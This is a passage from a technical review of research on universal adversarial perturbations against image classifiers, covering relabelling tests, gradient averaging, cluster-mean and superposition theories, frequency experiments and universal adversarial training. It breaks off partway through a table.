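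The other property is spatial invariance. As the shift test showed, targeted UAPs keep part of their effect when moved across the image, while single-image perturbations lose theirs. Park and colleagues give an argument for why this should happen:

1. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so the UAP should work on it too.
2. Now shift the photograph and the UAP together, so that the photograph returns to its original position. The network's answer should barely change, because convolutional networks respond in much the same way to a picture and its shifted copy.
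3. The result is the original photograph with a shifted UAP, and the network still gives the target class.

The argument does not involve class features and would apply equally to a meaningless texture, so spatial invariance provides little evidence about whether UAPs contain features of the target class. Semantic locality is the more relevant finding.

For the relabelling test, Park and colleagues used ten broad classes made from 60 ImageNet classes, and trained new ResNet-18 networks on photographs with perturbations of either kind. They kept only photographs on which the UAP had succeeded and reduced the comparison set to match. Accuracy on clean photographs, where chance is 10%, was:

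| Dataset and type of limit | Single-image perturbations | UAPs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes, total length | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, per pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length | 64.3% | 23.3% |

So UAPs look more like their target class than single-image perturbations do, but a new network learns far less about the class from them. Targeted UAPs also transferred less well to a second ResNet-18 and to VGG-16. For every class tested, these networks classified photographs as the target class less often with UAPs than with single-image perturbations.

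An accuracy of 26.5% is low enough that it might come entirely from robust features. A small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature, such as a visible outline, and a network might learn from that. To test this, Park and colleagues repeated the harsher version of the experiment, in which visible objects point to the wrong class. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above chance. Robust features therefore probably account for some of the signal, but not all of it.

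The researchers also varied the number of photographs that shared one perturbation. A perturbation made for one photograph is an ordinary single-image perturbation, and they counted one shared by 256 photographs as a UAP.

| Photographs per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network on clean photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

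Most of the loss occurs by 32 photographs, while recognisable shapes only become obvious from about 64. The two changes are therefore partly separate, and the visible bird hasn't simply replaced the useful signal.

The loss also does not come from several photographs sharing one budget. If it did, halving the budget for a single photograph should cause the same loss as adding a second photograph. Instead, single-image perturbations of half the length gave 76.6%, slightly better than those of full length and far above the 57.1% for pairs.

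These results weaken only part of the feature account. A targeted UAP is strong evidence for its class in the network it was made for, but judging by what another network can learn from it, it contains only a small part of what distinguishes real members of that class. The 2020 proposal by Zhang and colleagues concerns the UAP's effect on the network it was made for, so Park and colleagues don't contradict it. It would be wrong to infer from the 63% and 88% reported by Ilyas and colleagues that UAPs are equally rich in predictive patterns.

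The relabelling test may also underestimate what a UAP contains. If every photograph labelled "bird" carries nearly the same faint pattern, the new network can succeed in training by detecting that pattern, without learning anything that applies to other birds. Single-image perturbations vary from photograph to photograph, so the network has to learn what they have in common. Park and colleagues used more distinct UAPs and saw only marginal gains. But they also found that UAPs for the same target look alike even when the optimisation penalises similarity, so the added UAPs may not have provided much variety.

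They did get varied patterns by changing the labels. They trained a network to tell apart all 60 finer classes and aimed UAPs at the six kinds of bird. One pattern contained the outline of a chicken and another the neck of an ostrich. Convolution and the frequency content of photographs can't explain this variety, because neither depends on how the photographs are labelled. It is among the clearest signs that the shapes in targeted UAPs come from what the network has learned about classes, although the comparison was again by eye.

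What a person recognises in a UAP need not be what makes it work. A faint bird head that is obvious to a viewer can determine one network's prediction but have no effect on another's. Park and colleagues amplified a "bird" perturbation and tested it on a network trained to resist adversarial examples. It had no effect at any strength, though a UAP computed for that network did. A clearer bird might have been expected to work, because people find the gradients of such networks easier to recognise.

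### Averaging and the emergence of visible shapes

One explanation for why a bird appears only when many photographs share a perturbation is that the gradient for each photograph is the sum of two parts. One part is the same for every photograph and points towards the target class, while the other depends on the photograph and looks like noise. Averaging the gradients cancels the noise and leaves the shared part.

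Suppose the shared part has length 1 and the noise in each gradient is independent and has length 10. The average of n gradients still contains the shared part at length 1, but the noise shrinks to 10/√n:

| Gradients averaged | Shared part | Noise | Share of the energy in the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 99% |

A perturbation made from a single image would look like noise even though it contains the bird, and a UAP made from 10,000 photographs would show almost only the bird. The 10-to-1 ratio is only an illustration, but the trend matches the observation that shapes become clearer as more photographs share a perturbation. The argument leaves the source of the noise unexplained. One possibility is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

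Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that averaging can reveal hidden shapes, in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They averaged over networks instead of photographs. They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and made ten copies of each, adding slight random noise to every copy. For each photograph, they computed an untargeted single-image perturbation for every copy on each of 270 networks, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations.

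The averaged perturbations showed recognisable objects. To measure how recognisable they were, the researchers divided the 200 averages from one gradient attack into four sets and asked twelve people per set to label each average from the list of 20 classes. After the researchers removed the highest and lowest score in each set, the mean accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. Visual comparisons of UAPs have lacked a blind test, and this experiment is close to one.

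No one ran the human test on perturbations made without averaging, but VGG-16, which wasn't among the 270 networks, was tested on both kinds. It identified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations from the same attack and 5.5% of those from a single ResNet-50. For each of two other attacks, it identified 38.0% with averaging and about 5% without it.

Averaging also made the perturbations stronger. The researchers kept the sign of each pixel's change, set its size to about five brightness levels, and tested four networks. The networks' mean accuracy was 81.8% on clean photographs, 63.3% with perturbations from the single network and 13.2% with the averaged ones.

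Menn and colleagues argue that the recognisable part of the perturbation causes most of the drop in accuracy. When they applied the perturbation only to the labelled object, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. When they applied it only to the background, which covered a larger area, accuracy was between 61% and 69%. This shows that networks are more vulnerable in the object's area, but not that the recognisable shape is responsible. Networks rely on the object to classify the photograph, so other changes to it might also reduce accuracy more than changes elsewhere. A random texture of equal strength, confined to the object, would have been a useful control.

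The shapes in these averages differ from those in UAPs. In an untargeted attack, the average shows the photographed object with its contrast reversed. A frog's perturbation looks like a negative of that frog, and adding it to the photograph makes the frog fainter. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. A UAP can't work this way because one fixed image can't be the negative of thousands of different photographs.

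Targeted attacks are more comparable, because there the averages added parts of the new class, such as a larger and redder crest to turn a hen into a cock, or stripes to turn a Siamese cat into a tiger. Menn and colleagues chose closely related classes for these examples because there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, and these tend to differ between networks and cancel in the average. Averaging over photographs would have the same problem if each photograph needed a different change, so the argument requires the changes to have a part in common. This is plausible for a targeted UAP because the target class is the same for every photograph.

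### The plain sum as counter-evidence

If the averaging argument is right and a UAP is just the shared part of many single-image perturbations, adding these up should produce one. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet by summing the single-image perturbations for their whole sample of photographs and rescaling the result to various lengths. At a length of 2,000, the optimised UAP fooled the network on 85% of photographs. The sum fooled it on far fewer, as did a perturbation made for one random photograph and the average ImageNet picture.

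With so many perturbations in the sum, independent noise should have almost disappeared. Either the shared part was a poor UAP, or the perturbations had little in common.

The invented example with ten photographs shows how the second case can arise. DeepFool pushes each photograph towards its own nearest rival class, so a sum of these pushes divides its length among many classes and doesn't raise any class's score enough. Pushes with opposite signs can weaken the sum further by cancelling, as the slopes do in the earlier example of a pattern that adds s² to a score.

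Optimisation avoids both problems because it recomputes the gradients as the perturbation grows. Once the perturbation starts pushing photographs towards "brain coral", that class becomes the closest alternative for more of them, and their next gradients point the same way. The 2017 algorithm also skips photographs whose predicted label has already changed, so later updates come only from the others. The shared part is therefore partly a product of the search, and it may not exist in the gradients of the clean photographs, which are the only ones the plain sum uses.

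This limits the averaging argument but doesn't refute it. Each step of a modern attack averages gradients over a batch, so noise specific to single photographs will cancel while a common direction builds up. The 2017 comparison measured only how often the sum fooled the network, not whether it looked structured. It also used untargeted perturbations, for which the argument that they share a common part is weakest. A fairer test would add up single-image perturbations that all target one class, compare the sum with a UAP of the same length for that class, and ask people who don't know the target to name it in both.

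## Theories of feature geometry in simplified networks

If a network is simple enough, we can write a formula for its universal perturbation instead of searching for one. In one theory, the perturbation is a mixture of typical pictures from the training data. In another, it is a combination of features whose directions overlap inside the network.

### A perturbation made of cluster means

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied data that falls into k clusters. Each picture is its cluster's mean, μ, plus random noise, so the mean acts as a template. Every cluster has one of two labels, y = 1 or y = −1, and many clusters can share a label. With d pixel values per picture, the assumptions are:

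- Each mean has length √d, so a typical pixel value has size 1.
- The noise in each pixel has a standard deviation σ of at most 1.
- The means are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. If p is the largest inner product between two means, in absolute value, then k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) is at most (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10.

The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network of any width. It trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, until it classifies every training picture correctly with a small loss. The training set must be large enough to include every cluster.

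Under these conditions, the trained network classifies new pictures well, but a short vector fools it:

z = η(y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k)

The perturbation z is the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by the sign of its label, with the whole sum scaled by a positive number η. For almost every new picture x with label y, the network gives x − yz the wrong label. The length of z is at most on the order of √(d/(c²k)), where d is the input dimension, k is the number of clusters, and c is the share of clusters that have the rarer label. If the labels are balanced, z therefore becomes shorter relative to the pictures as the number of clusters grows.

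A second theorem shows that another two-layer network classifies the same data correctly and can be fooled only by a perturbation longer than √d/8, however many clusters there are. The weakness is therefore avoidable on this data.

The proof relies on an earlier result about where gradient flow leads. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a particular problem, which is to classify every training picture with a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights. From there the argument is:

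1. The conditions make each unit's weights a weighted sum of training pictures.
2. Nearly perpendicular clusters can't stand in for one another. The units that raise the output must therefore, between them, have a large component along every positive cluster's mean. The units that lower it must do the same for the negative clusters.
3. The output for a new picture is of moderate size, however many clusters there are.
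4. A step along z acts on the components for all k clusters at once. A step of length s changes the output by at least the order of s√(c²k/d), so a short step is enough to reverse its sign.

### The same argument in a linear classifier

A linear classifier shows where the √k comes from. Suppose the means are exactly perpendicular, there is no noise, and the weight vector is

w = (y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k)/d.

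The score w·μ is then 1 for every positive cluster and −1 for every negative one. Subtracting z lowers every score by ηk. With η slightly above 1/k, all the positive clusters get negative scores. The length of z is η√(kd), or about √(d/k). For 16 clusters, this is a quarter of a picture's length. Each template appears in z at only a sixteenth of its normal strength, but their 16 effects on the score add up.

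In the robust network, the small contributions that the attack depends on don't add up, because the thresholds remove them. The network has one unit for each cluster, and the unit for cluster j contributes y_j·ReLU(4μ_j·x/d − 2). For a positive template, its own unit gives 2 and all the others give 0. Subtracting the same z reduces the template's match with its own unit from 1 to 15/16, so the output falls only from 2 to 1.75. The match with each negative template rises from 0 to 1/16, but its unit responds only above 1/2. However, gradient flow doesn't lead to a network of this kind.

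The vector z isn't quite a UAP, because its sign depends on the label. One fixed sign fools the classifier on only one of the two classes, as in the theorem for flat boundaries.

The theorem covers only two labels, but the linear example extends to many. Suppose each class has m perpendicular templates and its logit is the sum of μ·x/d over them. A template gives its own class a logit of 1 and every other class a logit of 0. Adding slightly more than 1/m of each of class t's templates to any picture raises t's logit above 1, so the network labels every picture as t.

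This perturbation is a true UAP with a dominant label. It is essentially the average picture of class t, with length √(d/m). If each class had only one template, the perturbation would have to be as long as a picture. The weakness in this example therefore comes from classes whose members look very different.

### Whether the templates would be visible

The networks in these results are fully connected, and the argument doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. If we scrambled the pixels of every training picture in the same way, z would be scrambled that way too. Any visible structure in z must therefore come from the data.

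But a mixture of structured pictures need not look like any of them. Take four perpendicular templates of four pixels each:

| Template | Label |
|---|---|
| + + + + | 1 |
| + + − − | 1 |
| + − + − | −1 |
| + − − + | −1 |

The signed sum of the four templates is 0, 4, 0, 0, a single bright pixel. It is an excellent perturbation because the second pixel is positive in both templates with label 1 and negative in both with label −1, but nobody would guess the templates from it. Increasing the number of clusters, k, not only shortens z but also makes each template harder to recognise, because each has a smaller share of the perturbation's energy.

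Frequency is a stricter test than recognition. A mixture can't contain a frequency that all its components lack, and it will usually be smooth if they are smooth. Averages of photographs should be mostly broad shading, so if ImageNet UAPs were mixtures of such averages, they would depend on low frequencies. But Zhang and colleagues found that a high-pass UAP for VGG-16 was almost as strong as an unfiltered one. That perturbation therefore can't be made mainly of templates in the literal sense of cluster means.

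The theorem only partly explains transfer. Frei and colleagues prove that the same z fools every network that gradient flow can reach on this data, whatever its width or starting weights. This explains why perturbations transfer at all. But the theorem compares only two-layer networks that differ in width and weights, so it doesn't explain why ImageNet networks of different designs have different-looking UAPs, or why transfer depends on direction.

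Real photographs are also far from meeting the assumptions. For a picture with 150,528 values and σ = 1, the condition on the means fails for any number of clusters. For 16 perpendicular clusters, it holds only if σ is at most about 0.05, so pictures in a cluster could differ from their mean by only about 5% of the mean's length. The theorem describes the limit of very large d, and its bound on z has an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate what length of perturbation would fool an actual network. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters than the proof covers.

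### Superposition and interference

The second theory starts from the possibility that a network needs to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be perpendicular to each other, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this arrangement superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

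Three features in two dimensions can lie at 120 degrees to each other, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads each feature by projecting its internal state onto that feature's direction. A unit step along the first direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so they have no effect. A unit step against the first direction gives −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the other two features seem to be half present, an unwanted effect called interference.

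The arrangement works well on ordinary data if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Few features are then active at once, and the network can learn a negative bias that removes small amounts of interference. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up.

Suppose that n features, each a separate input value, have unit directions spread evenly over m dimensions. The best attack on one feature's reading changes each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with that feature's direction. This attack moves the reading √(n/m) times as far as an attack of the same length could without superposition. For the three features at 120 degrees, the factor is √1.5, or about 1.22.

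Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition is linked to adversarial vulnerability, using small networks that compress a list of sparse features and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. They varied the sparsity, which controls how much superposition the network uses, and limited the perturbation's length to 10% of an average input's. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They are cautious about real networks, and note that some convincing explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

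### When interference changes the label

The three features at 120 degrees interfere with each other, but they wouldn't make a classifier choose the wrong class. Every pair overlaps by the same amount, so the class with the most evidence still has the highest reading, and an attack can work only if the overlaps are uneven.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a suitable arrangement, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The third class overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second. In this example, a small perturbation pushes the network's answer from class 2 to class 1:

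| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Network's scores before | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Evidence after | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Network's scores after | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence after the attack, but class 1 has the highest score. The added evidence for class 3 should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2, but it accounts for half of the change in the difference between their scores.

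For a linear network, the best perturbation for turning class s into class t, under a limit on its length, is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W is the matrix that takes the input to the narrow layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The formula doesn't contain the input, so the same direction is best for every picture of class s. That makes it universal for that pair of classes. But the universality comes from the network being linear, as in the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Superposition determines only which inputs the perturbation changes and by how much.

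Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks on an artificial task. Each class has its own input values, and the correct answer is the class whose values have the largest sum. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack, and they count the attack as a success only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

Perturbations found by a standard gradient attack had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula. This is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient attack will follow it whether or not the features overlap. Accuracy under attack is more informative:

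| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along a row adds both classes and overlap, and the extra classes alone might make the task more fragile. But the network with six classes in two dimensions kept only 31.0% accuracy, while the one with five classes in five dimensions kept 92.0%. These networks have nearly the same number of classes, so overlap must account for most of the difference. With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

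The researchers also varied how the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlations between pairs of classes raised the transfer rate to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations linking all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred. In this theory, as in the one based on cluster means, perturbations transfer because networks learn from similar data.

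### Tests on image networks

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers and other image classifiers. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with a prediction based only on the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the class the attack reached, since the attack determines those.

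On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between measurement and prediction was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Part of this drop follows from algebra, because with two dimensions all ten class scores are functions of the same two numbers. Fixing how an attack changes two of the scores therefore largely determines how it changes the other eight.

The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with superposition in this layer as the main cause. When attacks could change each pixel by up to two brightness levels, the transformers kept 11.5% accuracy with the two-dimensional layer and 13.8% with the ten-dimensional one, although their accuracy on clean pictures rose from 58% to 89%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a general loss of capacity. However, giving the class directions far more room barely improved robustness.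 Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment didn't change those layers directly.

The pattern also appears without an explicit narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced a CIFAR-10 transformer's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. However, a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached nearly 100% accuracy, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. A shared arrangement of classes therefore can't explain transfer between networks of this kind, which matters because many newer models start from large-scale training.

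Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They worked with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability when features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, this training roughly halved the average overlap between features.

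In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could vary only robustness. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with adversarial perturbations of different sizes, including one trained with none. Since no one can count a real network's features directly, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries per state, the autoencoder reconstructed the internal states of the more robust networks more accurately.

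Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, and say they can't think of another change that would cause it. But adversarial training might also lower the error by making a network discard fine detail. The network's internal states might then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted how many dictionary entries were active for clean and attacked pictures. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128. A strong attack seems to activate many features at once, as the theory predicts. But features could also become active because the picture now looks like several classes, so the count doesn't establish that interference activated them.

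In both papers, the attacks on image networks use a separate perturbation for each image, so the link between superposition and UAPs is an inference from single-image attacks and toy networks.

### Templates or interfering features

The two theories make different predictions about how a UAP should look. If a UAP is a mixture of templates, it should have the frequencies and shapes of the training pictures, although a large mixture may hide the individual shapes. If it exploits interference, it should contain features whose only connection to the class it produces is that they overlap with that class inside the network.

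Gorton and Lewis use the second prediction to argue that ordinary adversarial perturbations look like noise because an attack changes many unrelated features by small amounts. This explanation fits single-image perturbations well, but it fails when applied directly to UAPs, which have visible structure.

Superposition could still be part of the explanation if the interference varies from photograph to photograph. A ReLU network responds to a small change only through its active units, and different photographs activate different units. The most useful combination of unrelated features might therefore differ between photographs and cancel out when a single perturbation has to work on all of them. The target's own feature would remain because it is useful for every photograph. The varying interference would then be the source of the noise in the averaging argument.

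The same cancellation might explain why Park and colleagues found, in their relabelling test, that new networks learn less from UAPs than from other adversarial perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks can learn from adversarially perturbed, relabelled pictures because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. If a UAP loses most of those combinations, a new network should learn less from it.

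The linear toy networks can't support this account, however, because their interference is the same for every input, so averaging wouldn't remove it. Cancellation requires a nonlinear network in which the interference varies enough across inputs, and the experiments on ResNet-18 didn't measure this variation. A first check would be to count the dictionary entries that are active for a UAP and for single-image perturbations of the same length. If most of the interference cancels, the UAP should activate fewer unrelated features.

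Neither theory predicts stripes or swirls without further assumptions. In the template theory, the visible structure comes from the images, which have too much energy at low frequencies to match ImageNet UAPs. The superposition models start with a given set of features that have no pixel layout, so they don't determine whether a combination of features looks like noise, a texture or a bird. In the early layers of a convolutional network, many features are edges and fine stripes repeated at every position. A combination of those would look like a texture even if none of their directions overlapped, because convolution tends to amplify wave-like patterns most.

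## Experiments that change the network or its training

Several explanations often fit the same perturbation. For example, fine stripes in a UAP could come from convolution, the training photographs or both. Measuring the stripes more carefully won't separate these causes, but changing the network or its training photographs can. If convolution causes the stripes, they should disappear when researchers train a network without shared filters on the same photographs. Stripes caused by the photographs should change when researchers train the network on different ones.

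These experiments are hard to interpret because an intervention rarely changes only one thing. A network trained on altered pictures usually classifies less accurately, and a network trained to resist attacks takes a larger perturbation to fool. Either change could affect the pattern by itself. Several of the best-controlled experiments also used single-image perturbations, so their results apply to UAPs only by inference.

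### Training pictures with altered frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, asked whether a network's sensitive directions follow the information in its training pictures. For each test picture, they used DeepFool to measure the margin, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label when the perturbation contains only waves from a narrow frequency band. They repeated this for bands from the lowest frequencies to the highest. A small margin means that the network is sensitive to the frequencies in that band.

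The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which only one direction carried information about the class. After training, the median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a set of three directions perpendicular to it. The network had become almost insensitive to directions that carried no information.

Networks trained on ImageNet and MNIST had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. This could be due to the pictures or to some property of the networks that makes them ignore fine detail. To find out, researchers wrote each picture as a sum of cosine waves and reversed the order of the frequencies, turning broad shading into fine detail and vice versa. They then trained new networks on the altered pictures. The margins reversed too, making these networks most sensitive to high frequencies.

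The flipped ImageNet network was less accurate than the ordinary one (68.1% compared with 76.2%), and their training settings differed. But lower accuracy is unlikely to be why the margins flipped, because they also flipped on MNIST, where a LeNet was almost equally accurate with both kinds of picture (99.35% and 99.34%). The new margins weren't an exact mirror image of the old ones, so the network's design may have some influence.

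CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive across the whole spectrum, so the flip had no obvious effect on them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead removed information from the training pictures, keeping only the lowest-frequency quarter of the waves in each one. A DenseNet-121 trained on these pictures became insensitive to high frequencies, although its accuracy on unfiltered test pictures fell only from 93.0% to 89.7%. The same thing happened when they trained a network on ordinary pictures and then for a few epochs on filtered ones.

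The effect was also reversible. Another DenseNet-121 learned from a mixture of coarse-only and fine-only versions of CIFAR-10:

| Stage of training | Accuracy on coarse pictures | Accuracy on fine pictures | Sensitive to high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 86.6% | 57.3% | Yes |
| Coarse pictures only | 87.8% | 10.0% | No |
| Both versions again | 86.1% | 59.1% | Yes |

This is strong evidence that a network's sensitivity to a frequency depends on whether the frequency helps it classify the training pictures. It supports Jetley and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable along the directions they use. It also helps to answer which waves a network is most sensitive to, a question the convolution argument leaves open.

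The experiments used a separate perturbation for each picture, and their results may not carry over to UAPs. A single-image perturbation can use any direction, but a UAP can use only directions that work on many images. If the results do carry over, a network trained on coarse pictures should have UAPs without fine textures, and one trained on flipped pictures should have UAPs with much finer textures than usual.

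### Filter width and shared weights

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Josue Ortega Caro and colleagues kept the pictures the same and changed the network. They trained four kinds of small network on CIFAR-10:

- Fully connected networks have a separate weight for every pixel.
- Full-width convolutional networks have filters as wide as the picture and use the same weights at every position.
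- Narrow convolutional networks have small filters and also use the same weights at every position.
- Locally connected networks have small filters, but with different weights at each position.

They then attacked every test picture separately and averaged the frequency spectra of the perturbations.

The perturbations for full-width convolutional networks were concentrated in relatively few waves. Based roughly on the published norms, the perturbations for linear networks with three hidden layers were as concentrated as a mix of about 240 equally strong waves for the full-width network, 590 for the fully connected one and 720 for the narrow one.

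The narrow convolutional networks also had more energy at high frequencies, especially with three hidden layers. The locally connected networks had less, although their filters were just as small. A bias towards fine detail therefore seems to require both small filters and the same weights at every position.

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the role of filter width by the Fourier uncertainty principle, according to which a pattern confined to a small space must contain a wide range of frequencies. Take a filter with only two weights, a and b. If a wave advances by an angle w from each pixel to the next, the filter's energy gain is

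a² + b² + 2ab cos(w).

A narrow filter's response changes gradually with frequency, so it can't respond to one frequency and ignore its neighbours. A filter as wide as the picture can single out one frequency. Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies, so a full-width filter can concentrate on a few of those, while a narrow one also responds to finer waves.

They checked this with filters 3, 7, 11, 15, 21 and 32 pixels wide. Smaller filters had a larger share of their learned weights' energy at high frequencies, and the difference grew with depth. This test measured weights, not perturbations, and the two are fairly loosely linked. The correlation between their spectra was between 0.24 and 0.50 across the different kinds of network.

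A further experiment tested which frequencies the networks learn to use. The researchers added a faint pattern to each picture, in both the training and test sets, that identified its class. The pattern was at low, middle or high frequencies. Without it, linear networks classify about 35% to 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With it, linear networks with three hidden layers reached these accuracies:

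| Network | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow convolutional | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolutional | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

The strength of the pattern differed between bands, so the columns can't be compared. Within the last column, the narrow convolutional network used a signal that the others largely missed. A fully connected linear network can compute anything the other linear networks can, so its failure must come from how training works, not from a lack of capacity. The experimenters tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network. Different tuning might narrow the gap between 98% and 41%, but it probably wouldn't close it.

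The training pictures also affect the perturbation spectra. The spectra for the four designs differed in the same way on CIFAR-100 but were similar on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail. This fits the experiments with altered frequencies. The pictures determine which frequencies are informative, and the design affects which of those the network learns to use.

Changing the architecture altered the frequency content of the perturbations, but the attack still fooled every network on at least 99.7% of pictures. The appearance of perturbations can therefore change without affecting whether they exist, in practice as well as in theory. The success rate is too close to 100% to show whether some architectures were harder to fool than others.

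### Transformers and grid patterns

The same group compared a ResNet-18 with vision transformers that divide CIFAR-10 pictures into squares 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide. Single-image perturbations for all three transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's did. The researchers report stopping the ResNet's training near 80% accuracy to match the transformers, but their accuracy table lists 92%, so the match may not have held. Transformers also differ from a ResNet in many ways besides the lack of ordinary convolutions.

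A second comparison avoids most of these problems. A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every square of the image, so the researchers built versions that gave each square its own weights and were otherwise identical. The perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies at every square size. With 4-pixel squares, the two versions had almost identical accuracy (80.1% and 80.2%), so accuracy can't explain the shift there. In the other two pairs, accuracy fell by about four percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that sharing weights across positions increases fine detail in perturbations, although the experiment used small images and single-image attacks.

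The width of the squares also matters for grid patterns because it sets the first layer's stride. Smaller squares gave perturbations with higher frequencies, as we would expect if the perturbations consisted of repeated tiles. In a row of 32 pixels, a tile repeated every eight pixels can contain waves of 4, 8, 12 and 16 cycles in addition to a uniform colour, while one repeated every two pixels can contain only the uniform colour and the wave of 16 cycles.

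But changing the square size changes both the filter width and the stride, and Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute the shift to width. Letting the squares overlap would reduce the stride without changing the filter, so the grid's spacing should shrink if stride causes it. In a convolutional network, the corresponding test is to remove one pooling layer, retrain, and check whether the spacing of any checkerboard in the perturbation changes.

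### Retraining on universal perturbations

Other experiments change what the network has to achieve during training but keep its design and the photographs the same. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make VGG-F immune to UAPs by training it on them. They computed ten UAPs for the network and trained it for five more epochs. Each photograph had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, scaled to the smallest strength that fooled the network on that photograph. They then computed a new UAP for the retrained network.

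One round of retraining lowered the fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2%. The rate rose to 80.0% after a second round with ten new UAPs, and no later round brought it below 76.2%.

A large shared subspace would explain why ten UAPs weren't enough. Another possibility is that the network learned to recognise those ten UAPs. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) suggests that such defences achieve so little because the network overfits to a fixed set of perturbations.

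Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, solved this problem by letting the perturbation change throughout training. They keep a single perturbation and alternate two steps on each small batch of photographs:

1. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs.
2. Adjust the perturbation to raise the loss, using the sign of its gradient, and clip it to the budget.

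This was far more effective. On CIFAR-10, with a per-pixel budget of 8, a new UAP reduced an ordinary wide ResNet's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2%, but the hardened network's only from 93.5% to 91.8%.

The hardened network has the same convolutional design and training pictures, so convolution and the statistics of photographs aren't enough to make a network vulnerable to small UAPs. The vulnerability also depends on the training objective, much as Frei and colleagues found for two-layer networks.

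### How the patterns of hardened networks look

Shafahi and colleagues also showed UAPs for AlexNets that were trained on ImageNet in three different ways. Each UAP could change a pixel by at most 10. One of the three, a low-compute training method, updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time instead of alternately.

| Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy with a new UAP | Pattern |
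|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% | Clear geometric structure |
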